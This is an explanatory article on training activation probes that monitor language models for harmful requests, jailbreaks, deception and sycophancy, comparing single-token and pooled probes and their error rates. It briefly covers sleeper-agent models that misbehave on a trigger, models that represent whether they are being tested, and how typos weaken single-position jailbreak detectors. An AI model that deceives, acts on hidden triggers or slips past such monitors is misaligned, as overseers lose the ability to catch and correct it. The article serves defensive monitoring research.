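# Probes that read many tokens: how to train them and when they are worth the cost

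## What a probe reads inside a language model

A probe is a small classifier that takes its input from inside a language model. As the model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These often carry information that no one has asked the model to report, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. A probe turns the activations into a score for one such property and leaves the model unchanged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces the simplest kind, the linear probe, to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Researchers have long used probes to study what a network represents, and developers now also use them as detectors. Kramár's team, at Google DeepMind, built theirs to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and the results informed the probes that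 Google runs on its Gemini models.

Probes are attractive mostly because they cost little to run. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic, whereas using a second language model of similar ability to check every conversation could double the cost.

A builder still has to decide which activations to use. A single-token probe reads the activation at one chosen token, often the last, while a multi-token probe combines activations from many tokens into one decision. The choice matters because of what an activation can and cannot hold.

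### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model can process a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Tokens can include spaces, so "red" at the start of a line and " red" in the middle of one can be different tokens. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is three-quarters of a word per token, so a 750-word email is about 1,000 tokens long.

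The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation at a token after a given layer as the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. In the three models the paper studies, d is several thousand. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B have 32 layers, and Gemma-3-12B has 48.

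Every token has one activation per layer, and most builders use a single layer, often near the middle of the model. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer slightly below the midpoint, tested ten depths, and found that their choice performed almost as well as the best one. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B by testing candidate layers on held-out data.

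Most large language models predict each token from the ones before it, a setup that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call causal language modelling. Information in these models moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the attention block at the tenth token can draw on only the first ten tokens. In the question "How do I kill a Python process?", the activation at "kill" can reflect only "How do I kill", because the words that make the question innocent come later. The activation at the question mark can reflect the whole sentence.

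*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard model, for practically any setting of its weights, two different prompts never produce the same activation at the last token. In principle, that activation identifies the entire prompt, which might suggest that a probe needs only the last token.

An activation can identify a prompt without making the prompt's properties easy to read. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built to recover a prompt uses the activations at every position, and they left recovering it efficiently from the last activation alone to future work. A probe is much simpler than their algorithm. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) describe the context inside any one activation as compressed and filtered, and argue that combining positions recovers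 signal that no single position retains. This is consistent with one activation identifying the whole prompt if "retains" means "keeps in a form that a simple probe can use".

### The linear probe

Let x be an activation, a vector of d numbers. A linear probe has one weight for each of them, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It computes

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

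The number z, called the logit, can take any value, and the sigmoid function converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −4 gives about 0.02. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the logit measures how far an activation lies along it. A linear probe therefore works only if the model represents the property along something close to a straight line.

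The builder finds w and b by logistic regression. This takes a collection of texts with labels, y = 1 for texts that have the property and y = 0 for the rest. The builder runs them through the model, stores the activations, and searches for the w and b that make the average of the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. For a harmless text, it is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 3.9 at p = 0.98. During training, each example changes w by an amount proportional to (y − p)x. This moves w towards the activations of positive examples that scored too low and away from those of negative examples that scored too high. Examples whose score is already close to the label barely change w.

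When a probe has more weights than training examples, some w nearly always separates the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Builders therefore usually penalise large weights and test the probe on texts that were not used to train it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used a typical method in *Beyond AUROC*. They trained a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They penalised the squared size of the weights, and chose the layer by repeatedly training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth.

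### One label for a table of numbers

The formula above takes one activation, but a text of n tokens has n activations. Together they form a table with one row per token and d columns. For the 750-word email and a model with d = 4,096, the table holds about four million numbers.

Those four million numbers usually come with only one label. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes that Anthropic trained to detect harmful content in conversations with its Claude models. Each training example was a whole exchange between a user and the assistant, and its label recorded whether the exchange contained harmful content, but not where. Labels for whole texts take much less work to produce than labels for individual tokens. Token labels would also be hard to define, because it is not obvious which words in a set of instructions for making a poison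 are the harmful ones.

Something has to reduce n rows to one score, and the step that does so is pooling. Kramár and colleagues lay out nearly all the designs in use as variations on one sequence of operations, which in slightly simplified form goes:

1. Transform each activation separately: y_j = g(x_j)
2. Score each result: s_j = w·y_j
3. Pool the scores of all the tokens into one: s = pool(s₁, …, s_n)

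Adding the constant b and applying the sigmoid turns s into a probability. In the simplest multi-token probe, g leaves its input unchanged and the pooling step takes the mean. A more complex probe might use a small neural network for g, take the highest token score instead of the mean, or learn how much weight to give each token. A single-token probe also fits this scheme if the pooling step keeps only one token's score.

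Some papers reverse the last two steps. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes pooling as merging all the activations into a single vector, which the classifier then scores. For a linear probe with mean pooling, the order makes no difference, because the mean of the scores w·x_j equals w times the mean activation. The same is true of any weighted average. The order does matter for the maximum, or if the sigmoid comes before the averaging. If four tokens have logits of 10, −2, −2 and −2, their mean is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 and a "yes". If each logit is converted to a probability first, the mean is 0.34, a "no". The strong token loses most of its influence because a probability cannot exceed 1, however large the logit.

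### Measuring the errors

A probe outputs a score. To turn that score into a decision, the builder sets a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

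The usual way to choose a threshold is to fix a maximum false positive rate. The builder scores a set of harmless texts and sets the threshold so that only that share scores above it. With 1,000 harmless texts and a maximum of 1%, ten may exceed the threshold. This works only if the traffic resembles those texts, so a false positive rate means little unless the harmless texts used to measure it are described. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate on a curated collection of instructions and then moved to prompts from real users, their linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of the harmless prompts.

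Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates from all their test sets into one weighted average, which they call test error. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on innocent questions that look like attacks. Because of this weighting, a test error of 2.5% does not mean that the probe misjudges 2.5% of texts.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

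AUROC covers all thresholds, including those that produce too many false positives for any operator to use. For example, a probe might score 40% of harmful texts above all but 0.5% of harmless texts, and the other 60% above all but 8%. Its AUROC would be 0.4 × 0.995 + 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.95, which looks excellent. The table compares this probe's results on a balanced test set and on traffic where one conversation in a thousand is harmful.

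| False positive rate | Detection rate | Test set: 500 harmful, 500 harmless | Traffic: 100 harmful, 99,900 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 200 caught, 5 false alarms | 40 caught, 999 false alarms |
| 8% | 100% | 500 caught, 40 false alarms | 100 caught, 7,992 false alarms |

The same probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on the test set and in traffic. Nearly every alarm on the test set is right. In traffic, the stricter threshold gives about 25 false alarms for each true one and still misses most of the harmful conversations. The looser threshold gives 80 false alarms for each true one.

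The share of alarms that are correct is the precision, and it depends on how common harmful texts are. If that prevalence is π, then

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) report that a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions contained attacks, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Their detector used records of an agent's tool calls rather than activations, but the arithmetic is the same for a probe. As an example of what operators aim for, the complete system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flags 0.05% of production traffic, or 50 conversations in 100,000.

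Researchers therefore often report the detection rate at a fixed 1% false positive rate. Probes look much weaker by this measure than by AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues tested linear probes on four fairly small, older chat models against twelve families of jailbreaks. Mean AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.95, and mean detection at a 1% false positive rate ranged from 19% to 42%. McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations with serious real-world stakes. Mean AUROC in their study exceeded 0.91, but their best probe detected 43% of these conversations at a 1% false positive rate. Monitors can still miss many cases when more false positives are allowed. One in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which combined activations with observable signals, had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected 64% of cases at a 5% false positive rate and 74% at 10%.

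A probe can also score well on average yet miss every attack at a particular threshold. On Vicuna, one of the four models, the linear probe of Tehabsim and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.885 on a family of jailbreaks that append an adversarial suffix to the request. With a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it caught none of them. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but not higher than the top few per cent, which set the threshold.

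The detection rate at one fixed false positive rate can be noisy, because a tiny shift in the threshold can change it greatly when scores bunch together. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a detector that compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts. On the same suffix attacks against Llama-2, its detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

An earlier Anthropic study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used a compromise, log-space AUROC. It is again an area under the curve, but only over false positive rates from 0.001 to 0.1, and with that axis on a logarithmic scale. Scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1, it can be written as

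log-space AUROC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ (detection rate at f) / f df, for f from 0.001 to 0.1

False positive rates from 0.1% to 1% now count for half the total, whereas in ordinary AUROC everything below 1% contributes at most a hundredth. Random guessing scores about 0.02 on this scale rather than 0.5, so the two kinds of AUROC are not comparable. The imaginary probe with an ordinary AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.29.

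## Deciding what the probe is for: testing a representation or detecting cases

Someone who runs a detector cares about its error rates. Much of the standard advice on probes comes from researchers who instead wanted to know what information a network represents at a particular point inside it, so they kept their probes simple and let them read very little. A builder who follows that advice for a detector may lose accuracy for no benefit.

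### The probe as a measuring instrument

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear probe on the output of each layer in image-classification networks to predict the image's category. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the network's input got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error fell to 77% about halfway through the network and 31% at the last block.

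Later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones, because they compute everything from the earlier layers' output. But a weighted sum can separate the categories more easily in the later layers. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and the same picture printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only from the picture. A linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum can separate the categories. If it succeeds on the activation at one layer and one position, the information is linearly available there.

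Testing what a model represents requires a weak probe, because a strong one can compute the answer itself. A copy of ResNet-50 trained as a "probe" on raw pixels would classify photographs well, but this would show only that the pixels contain the necessary information. The same problem arises with language models. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last activation practically always identifies the whole prompt, so a powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn to compute almost any property of the prompt from it, including properties the model never computed. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activation's values, so its success is better evidence of what the model computed.

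Another reason Alain and Bengio kept their probes linear is that a linear probe's loss has no local minima in which training could get stuck, so a poor score reflects the activations and not bad luck in training. Probes with several layers lose this guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use them.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) traces the custom of giving a probe only one or two vectors to the same worry about complexity. Linear probes never required this restriction. Alain and Bengio, for example, pooled the features from all positions in the image when they probed ResNet-50.

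### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang also found a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe reads the activation for one word and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. From the same sentences they built a control task:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random.
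2. Give the word that tag wherever it occurs, whatever its role in the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design to predict the random tags, and test it on other sentences.

"Dog" might become a past-tense verb and "ran" a comma, in every sentence. ELMo has no reason to represent these pairings, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

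They compared linear probes with MLP probes, which pass the activation through a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) before scoring it. The network's hidden units are the intermediate numbers it computes.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

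All three probes are about equally good at real tagging. But the large MLP probe did nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes trained on it partly use the word as a shortcut to its tag.

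Other researchers shared the worry but disputed the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task does not resemble language, since "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb, and the best possible solver only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that the method suits properties of single words, but it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is small only if the probe is both accurate and simple.

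Even a well-chosen linear probe provides limited evidence about a representation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but the low accuracy with the first labels could have been mistaken for proof that it did not. Some properties are represented in other ways. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. When a linear probe succeeds, it shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to produce its output.

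### What changes when the aim is a detector

In Hewitt and Liang's second task, the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, was right 89.0% of the time and had a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP probe with two hidden layers was right 93.9% of the time, with a selectivity of 1.9. A researcher who wants to know how much grammar ELMo represents has reason to distrust the extra 4.9 points, since the MLP probe may have worked out some of the grammar itself. Someone who wants a grammar checker would choose the MLP probe, because its error rate on sentences outside the training set is 6.1% rather than 11.0%, and it doesn't matter to the checker's users whether ELMo or the probe did the computing.

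The example also shows that low selectivity is different from overfitting. A probe that overfits does well on its training data and badly on new data, but the MLP probe did better on new data too. Hewitt and Liang also report that the usual methods of closing the gap between training and test accuracy do not reliably make a probe selective.

A detector, then, should be judged by its errors on new data and the compute it uses, and linearity matters only if it improves one of these. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise researchers to use the least expressive probe that will do, but they treat safety filters differently, because a filter has to flag danger and need not explain the mechanism behind it. Their example is a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt.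 The researchers gave the model pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average final-token activation for "no" from the average for "yes", and used the difference as the probe's direction. This linear single-token probe was the right choice because it detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%.

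Restricting a probe to a single position also serves no purpose in a detector. In a test, the restriction shows where the information is, but a detector doesn't need to locate it, and the model has already computed the activations at all the other tokens. In Kramár and colleagues' comparison of detectors, "linear probe" means one that averages its scores over every token. The restriction can even distort a test. In *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that standard linear probing can underestimate image models whose training favours local features over one summary of the whole image.

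Testing a representation and detecting cases can lead to opposite choices of probe from the same result. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones, but the pattern across models and layers stayed the same. The researchers sensibly kept the linear probes because they were studying that pattern, whereas someone building a detector would have chosen the non-linear probes for their accuracy.

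The old restrictions apply again when someone treats an alarm as evidence about the model. Error rates are enough to judge a detector's output, such as "This conversation probably contains deception." But even accurate alarms don't support a claim about a representation, such as "The model represented its answer as a lie," if the probe itself computed whether the answer was a lie.

### Reasons to keep the probe simple anyway

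Someone building a detector may still want a simple probe because labelled data is scarce. With activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while an MLP probe with 100 hidden units has about 410,000 and can more easily fit chance patterns in a few hundred examples. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in a weighted average. *In-Context Probing* (2023), which aimed at settings with little data, compared this kind of probe with logistic regression. On Google's FLAN-T5 models, logistic regression was just as effective and needed less computation.

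Errors on new data are already the standard in this argument. The simpler probe is predicted to make fewer of them, and only data can show whether it does. Theory gives little help. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard bound to estimate that 65,536 training examples bring a linear probe of this size within 0.039 of the best achievable accuracy. However, the estimate is based on 2³² × 4,097 possible probes, whereas 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each allow (2³²)^4,097. With the correct count, the bound is about 1.7, which guarantees nothing because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1.

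*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a probe can work with very few positive examples if it has many negative ones, which ordinary traffic supplies. One of the test tasks was spam detection, which is easy for current models, so the result may not apply to subtler kinds of misbehaviour.

A linear probe that averages over all tokens has exactly as many weights as one that reads only the last token, so scarce data is not a reason to read a single token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained probes for high-stakes situations on synthetic prompts and tested them on real conversations. The AUROC was 0.774 for averaging, 0.755 for an attention probe and 0.69 for last-token probes. The attention probe had done slightly better than averaging on held-out synthetic prompts, so the simpler pooling rule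 may have generalised a little better. However, the margin is small and comes from one model with 8 billion parameters.

A linear probe is also useful because it has a single direction, w. The builder can score each token along w to see which words raised the probe's score, or steer the model by adding w to its activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Both uses remain possible when the probe reads many tokens. If an attention probe gives the tokens' activations x₁ to x_n the weights a₁ to a_n, its score is w·(a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n) plus a constant, so w is still one direction. An MLP probe has no such direction.

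The best detector also doesn't usually supply the best direction for steering. The same study compared logistic regression with the difference between the average activations of the two classes, the method used for sleeper agents. It scaled each direction so that adding one unit moved the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. It then added two units to honest transcripts and measured how far the model's judgement moved towards "deceptive", where 1 is the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The difference of averages moved it by 1.53 and logistic regression by only 0.13, although logistic regression with averaging was better at detecting deception on new data. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, the attention probe's direction moved the model's judgement most consistently.

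A builder who also wants to steer can compute a second vector with one subtraction, and choose the detector based on the errors it makes. Experiments can show which vector steers best, but how much accuracy to give up for a detector that is easier to inspect depends on the operator's priorities.

The remaining worry is that an expressive probe will exploit accidental cues. Hewitt and Liang found a likely case when they compared their tagging probes' mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, though the correct tag was singular. They suspect that it combined a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was a name. The linear probe was less able to do this and made the mistake less often. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case in models of molecules and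 materials, where probes built from decision trees reconstructed information about chemical composition that the researchers had removed from the activations.

If a probe pieces together a weak signal itself, it can't be used to test the representation, because its result no longer describes the representation. The same ability makes a detector better, provided the signal is still there in use. The danger for a detector is relying on cues that go with the label in the training data but not in real traffic, and linear probes do this too. In *The Illusion of Intent*, linear probes for malicious requests had an AUROC of 1.0, but it fell below 0.10, far worse than guessing, after the researchers removed the most telling words. To find out whether expressive probes rely on such cues more than linear ones do, a builder has to test both on harmful and harmless texts that share the same vocabulary.

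## When one token is enough

On some tasks, a single-token probe does as well as any other design. It works when the token it reads already contains the relevant information, which depends on how the text ends and what the model has to predict next.

### What the last token carries

A language model predicts the next token from the final-layer activation at the last position, so that activation must hold all the information the prediction depends on, wherever in the text it came from. If a restaurant review breaks off after "Overall, the experience was", the next word depends on the reviewer's opinion, so the attention blocks have to move information about that opinion to the position of "was".

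One token can also be enough when the text ends in a judgement. In the sycophancy tests of *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant agrees or disagrees in one line. The replies are nearly identical until the final word. On arithmetic claims, a subject absent from the training data, the best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.879. The probes that averaged over the reply did worst, because averaging mixes one informative token with many that barely differ between replies.

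Training puts no such pressure on the model to carry forward information that doesn't help predict the next word. That information can stay at earlier positions, where later tokens can reach it through attention. Suppose a long conversation contains one question about making a nerve agent and ends with "Thanks. Now fix the typo in my title." The next words depend on the title, so the last activation may hold little information about the nerve agent question. A last-token probe can also miss evidence spread over a whole conversation, which is probably why the one McKenzie and colleagues tested did consistently poorly on high-stakes conversations.

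Late tokens usually carry much of the relevant information. *Monkey Jump* (2026) trained linear classifiers on activations from several positions. A token near the end gave 82–90% accuracy, compared with 47–57% for the first token, and pooling over all tokens added only one to three points. But the best method can differ even between closely related tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance content in text. The last token worked best for the environmental task, and taking the maximum over tokens worked best for the other two.

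### The last token against pooling on the same texts

Sadeghi and Becker compared reading positions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Each truthfulness text was a question from the TruthfulQA dataset followed by one true or false answer, and each sentiment text was the first 120 words of a Yelp review. They used no chat template, so the last token was part of the answer or review.

Their probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, adjusted for how much activations vary within each class. They scored held-out texts in three ways:

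1. **Last token:** fit the direction on last-token activations and score the last token.
2. **Max pooling:** keep that same direction, score every token and take the highest score.
3. **Mean pooling:** average the activations of each text, fit a new direction on the averages and score the average.

The table gives the AUROC of the last-token probe and how far each kind of pooling moved it.

| Task | Model | Last token | Change with max pooling | Change with mean pooling |
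|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the last token was significantly better in eight of the twelve cases: all six with max pooling, and truthfulness with mean pooling in LLaMA and Gemma. It was never significantly worse, and the small gains from averaging on sentiment were not significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm on sentiment because opinions appear throughout the review.

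From the losses under max pooling, Sadeghi and Becker conclude only that a direction fitted at the end of a text does not transfer to every token. Activations in the middle of a text have their own averages and spread, so such a direction may score them badly. Sadeghi and Becker did not train a direction on all tokens, so we can't tell from their result whether one would do worse.

The test of mean pooling was fairer because its direction was fitted on averaged activations. The gap between mean pooling and the last token never exceeded 0.016 either way, which is too small to decide the design on its own. The texts were also short, so there was little chance for evidence to be lost before the last token.

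### Formatting tokens and typos

Chat templates add marker tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The last token before the reply is usually one of these markers rather than a word, so a probe that reads "the last token" often reads a marker.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, these activations were mostly closer to the average for requests that were equally harmful or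 harmless. At the last template token, they were closer to the average for requests that the model had handled the same way, by refusing or complying.

This fits the argument about the next word, since the first word of a reply depends on whether the model is about to refuse. But a probe trained to detect harmful requests from the last template token can learn to predict refusal instead. It would then be right on plain harmful requests but miss successful jailbreaks, which an operator most wants to catch. The training data should therefore include successful jailbreaks, and reading the end of the request instead is also worth trying.

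Some template tokens may hold almost nothing useful. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a probe on the last token after the template to see whether six models represented a prompt as a test or as real use. In five of them, the probe worked best from the middle layers onward. In Nemotron3-49B, it worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so the study also reported an average over all prompt tokens for that model.

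A probe that reads a single position is also fragile. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, reading the marker at the end of the user's turn. They added about three ordinary typos to each test message, such as a neighbouring key in the last word or a full stop instead of a question mark. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A small neural network at the same position lost just as much, so the problem was the position, not the use of a linear probe. Probes that pooled over the whole message lost at most half a percentage point.

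This happens because a typo mainly disturbs the activations near it. A typo rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of that effect remained about ten tokens later. A marker directly after a mistyped last word therefore gets nearly the full disturbance. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, pooling no longer gave full protection. An attention probe lost 3.8 points, the single-token probe lost 6.9, and an MLP probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8.

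### Reading at the answer

An earlier remedy was to find the token that matters and probe it instead of the last one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct. They defined the exact answer tokens as those that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

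The AUROC of their probes was high right after the question, fell as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again somewhat towards the end. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last generated token to the last token of the exact answer raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same change raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.95 on mathematics but only from 0.81 to 0.83 on trivia.

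A drawback of this method is that something has to find the exact answer first. Orgad and colleagues prompted a separate language model to do it, which removes much of a probe's saving in compute. The method also doesn't suit many things that detectors look for, such as a conversation that turns threatening over twenty messages, because they have no exact answer. The token's position matters less for some research questions than for others. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tried the final token of the answer, the token before the exact answer and the last token of the exact answer, and found the same trends at all three.

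### Appending a question

If the model gathers whatever the next word depends on, a builder can choose what that is by adding a question. The method goes as follows:

1. The model processes the text as usual and keeps its stored intermediate results (its cache).
2. The builder's program appends a fixed question, such as "Does the passage contain violence? Answer Yes or No", and the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
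3. The model processes only the added tokens. The next word would now be the verdict, so the evidence has to come together at the final token.
4. A linear probe reads the activation at that token. The model does not have to write an answer.
5. The program discards the added tokens, and the model replies to the user as if they had never been there.

The builder trains the probe on labelled texts, each with the same question attached, so the probe can learn a decision boundary that differs from the model's own yes-or-no answer.

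Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The probe with a question beat the plain last-token probe, most clearly when there were few training examples. It also did relatively well when trained on English and tested on other languages. Every kind of probe detected wrong factual answers far better than the model's own "Yes" or "No" did.

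Sentiment was again the exception. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the plain last token of a review already holds most of the sentiment signal, which agrees with the high last-token scores that Sadeghi and Becker found on Yelp.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of reused activations, Cunningham and colleagues used a longer suffix, of about 90 words, to find requests for help with biological weapons. The suffix includes a warning that harmful content may be disguised as fiction or hidden behind code words, and it ends with "The dialog was", so that the verdict has to come next. The probe that used this suffix performed about as well as one that scored every token and smoothed the scores.

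*Latent Undertow* also found that a fixed suffix helps by moving the reading position away from the user's typos. With a 30-token suffix, the same typos lowered performance by only 0.6 points instead of 12.

### Which part of the question helps

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) compared suffixes of similar length on three open models. One suffix was an instruction to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another was the same instruction with the meaningless labels A and B, and a third was a fact about the ocean. They tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training.

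On Llama-3.1-8B, the irrelevant fact did not change AUROC, while the real labels and the empty labels, A and B, both raised it by nearly four points. The overall ranking seems to depend more on asking the model to classify than on what the classes are. The labels did matter at a 1% false positive rate, where average detection over nine attack datasets rose from 31% to 51% with the real labels and fell to 22% with A and B. The pattern was weaker on Gemma-4-12B, where both sets of labels helped, and Qwen3.5-9B gained little from either. David and Fomin warn that detection at this threshold is noisy, but a builder loses nothing by naming the real classes.

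They also attached the suffixes to multi-token probes, so we can compare a question with pooling. The table shows mean AUROC on the nine datasets, using the suffix with real labels.

| Model | One token | One token and question | Attention probe | Attention probe and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.953 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.953 |

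With a question, the single-token probe did as well as or slightly better than an attention probe without one. An attention probe with a question did best on all three models, so the other tokens still help when there is a question. The prompts in these datasets were single messages, and the comparison may differ for long conversations.

### What the question costs

The price depends on how much of the model's earlier work the builder can reuse. Tillman and Mossing rewrote each conversation as plain text before adding the question, so the model had to read it again. Let G be the cost of the original conversation, P the cost of rereading it and Q the cost of the question. For N different properties, the total is roughly

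- G + N × P if a question also comes before the text
- G + P + N × Q if it comes only after the text
- G + N × Q if the program appends it to the live conversation and reuses the cache

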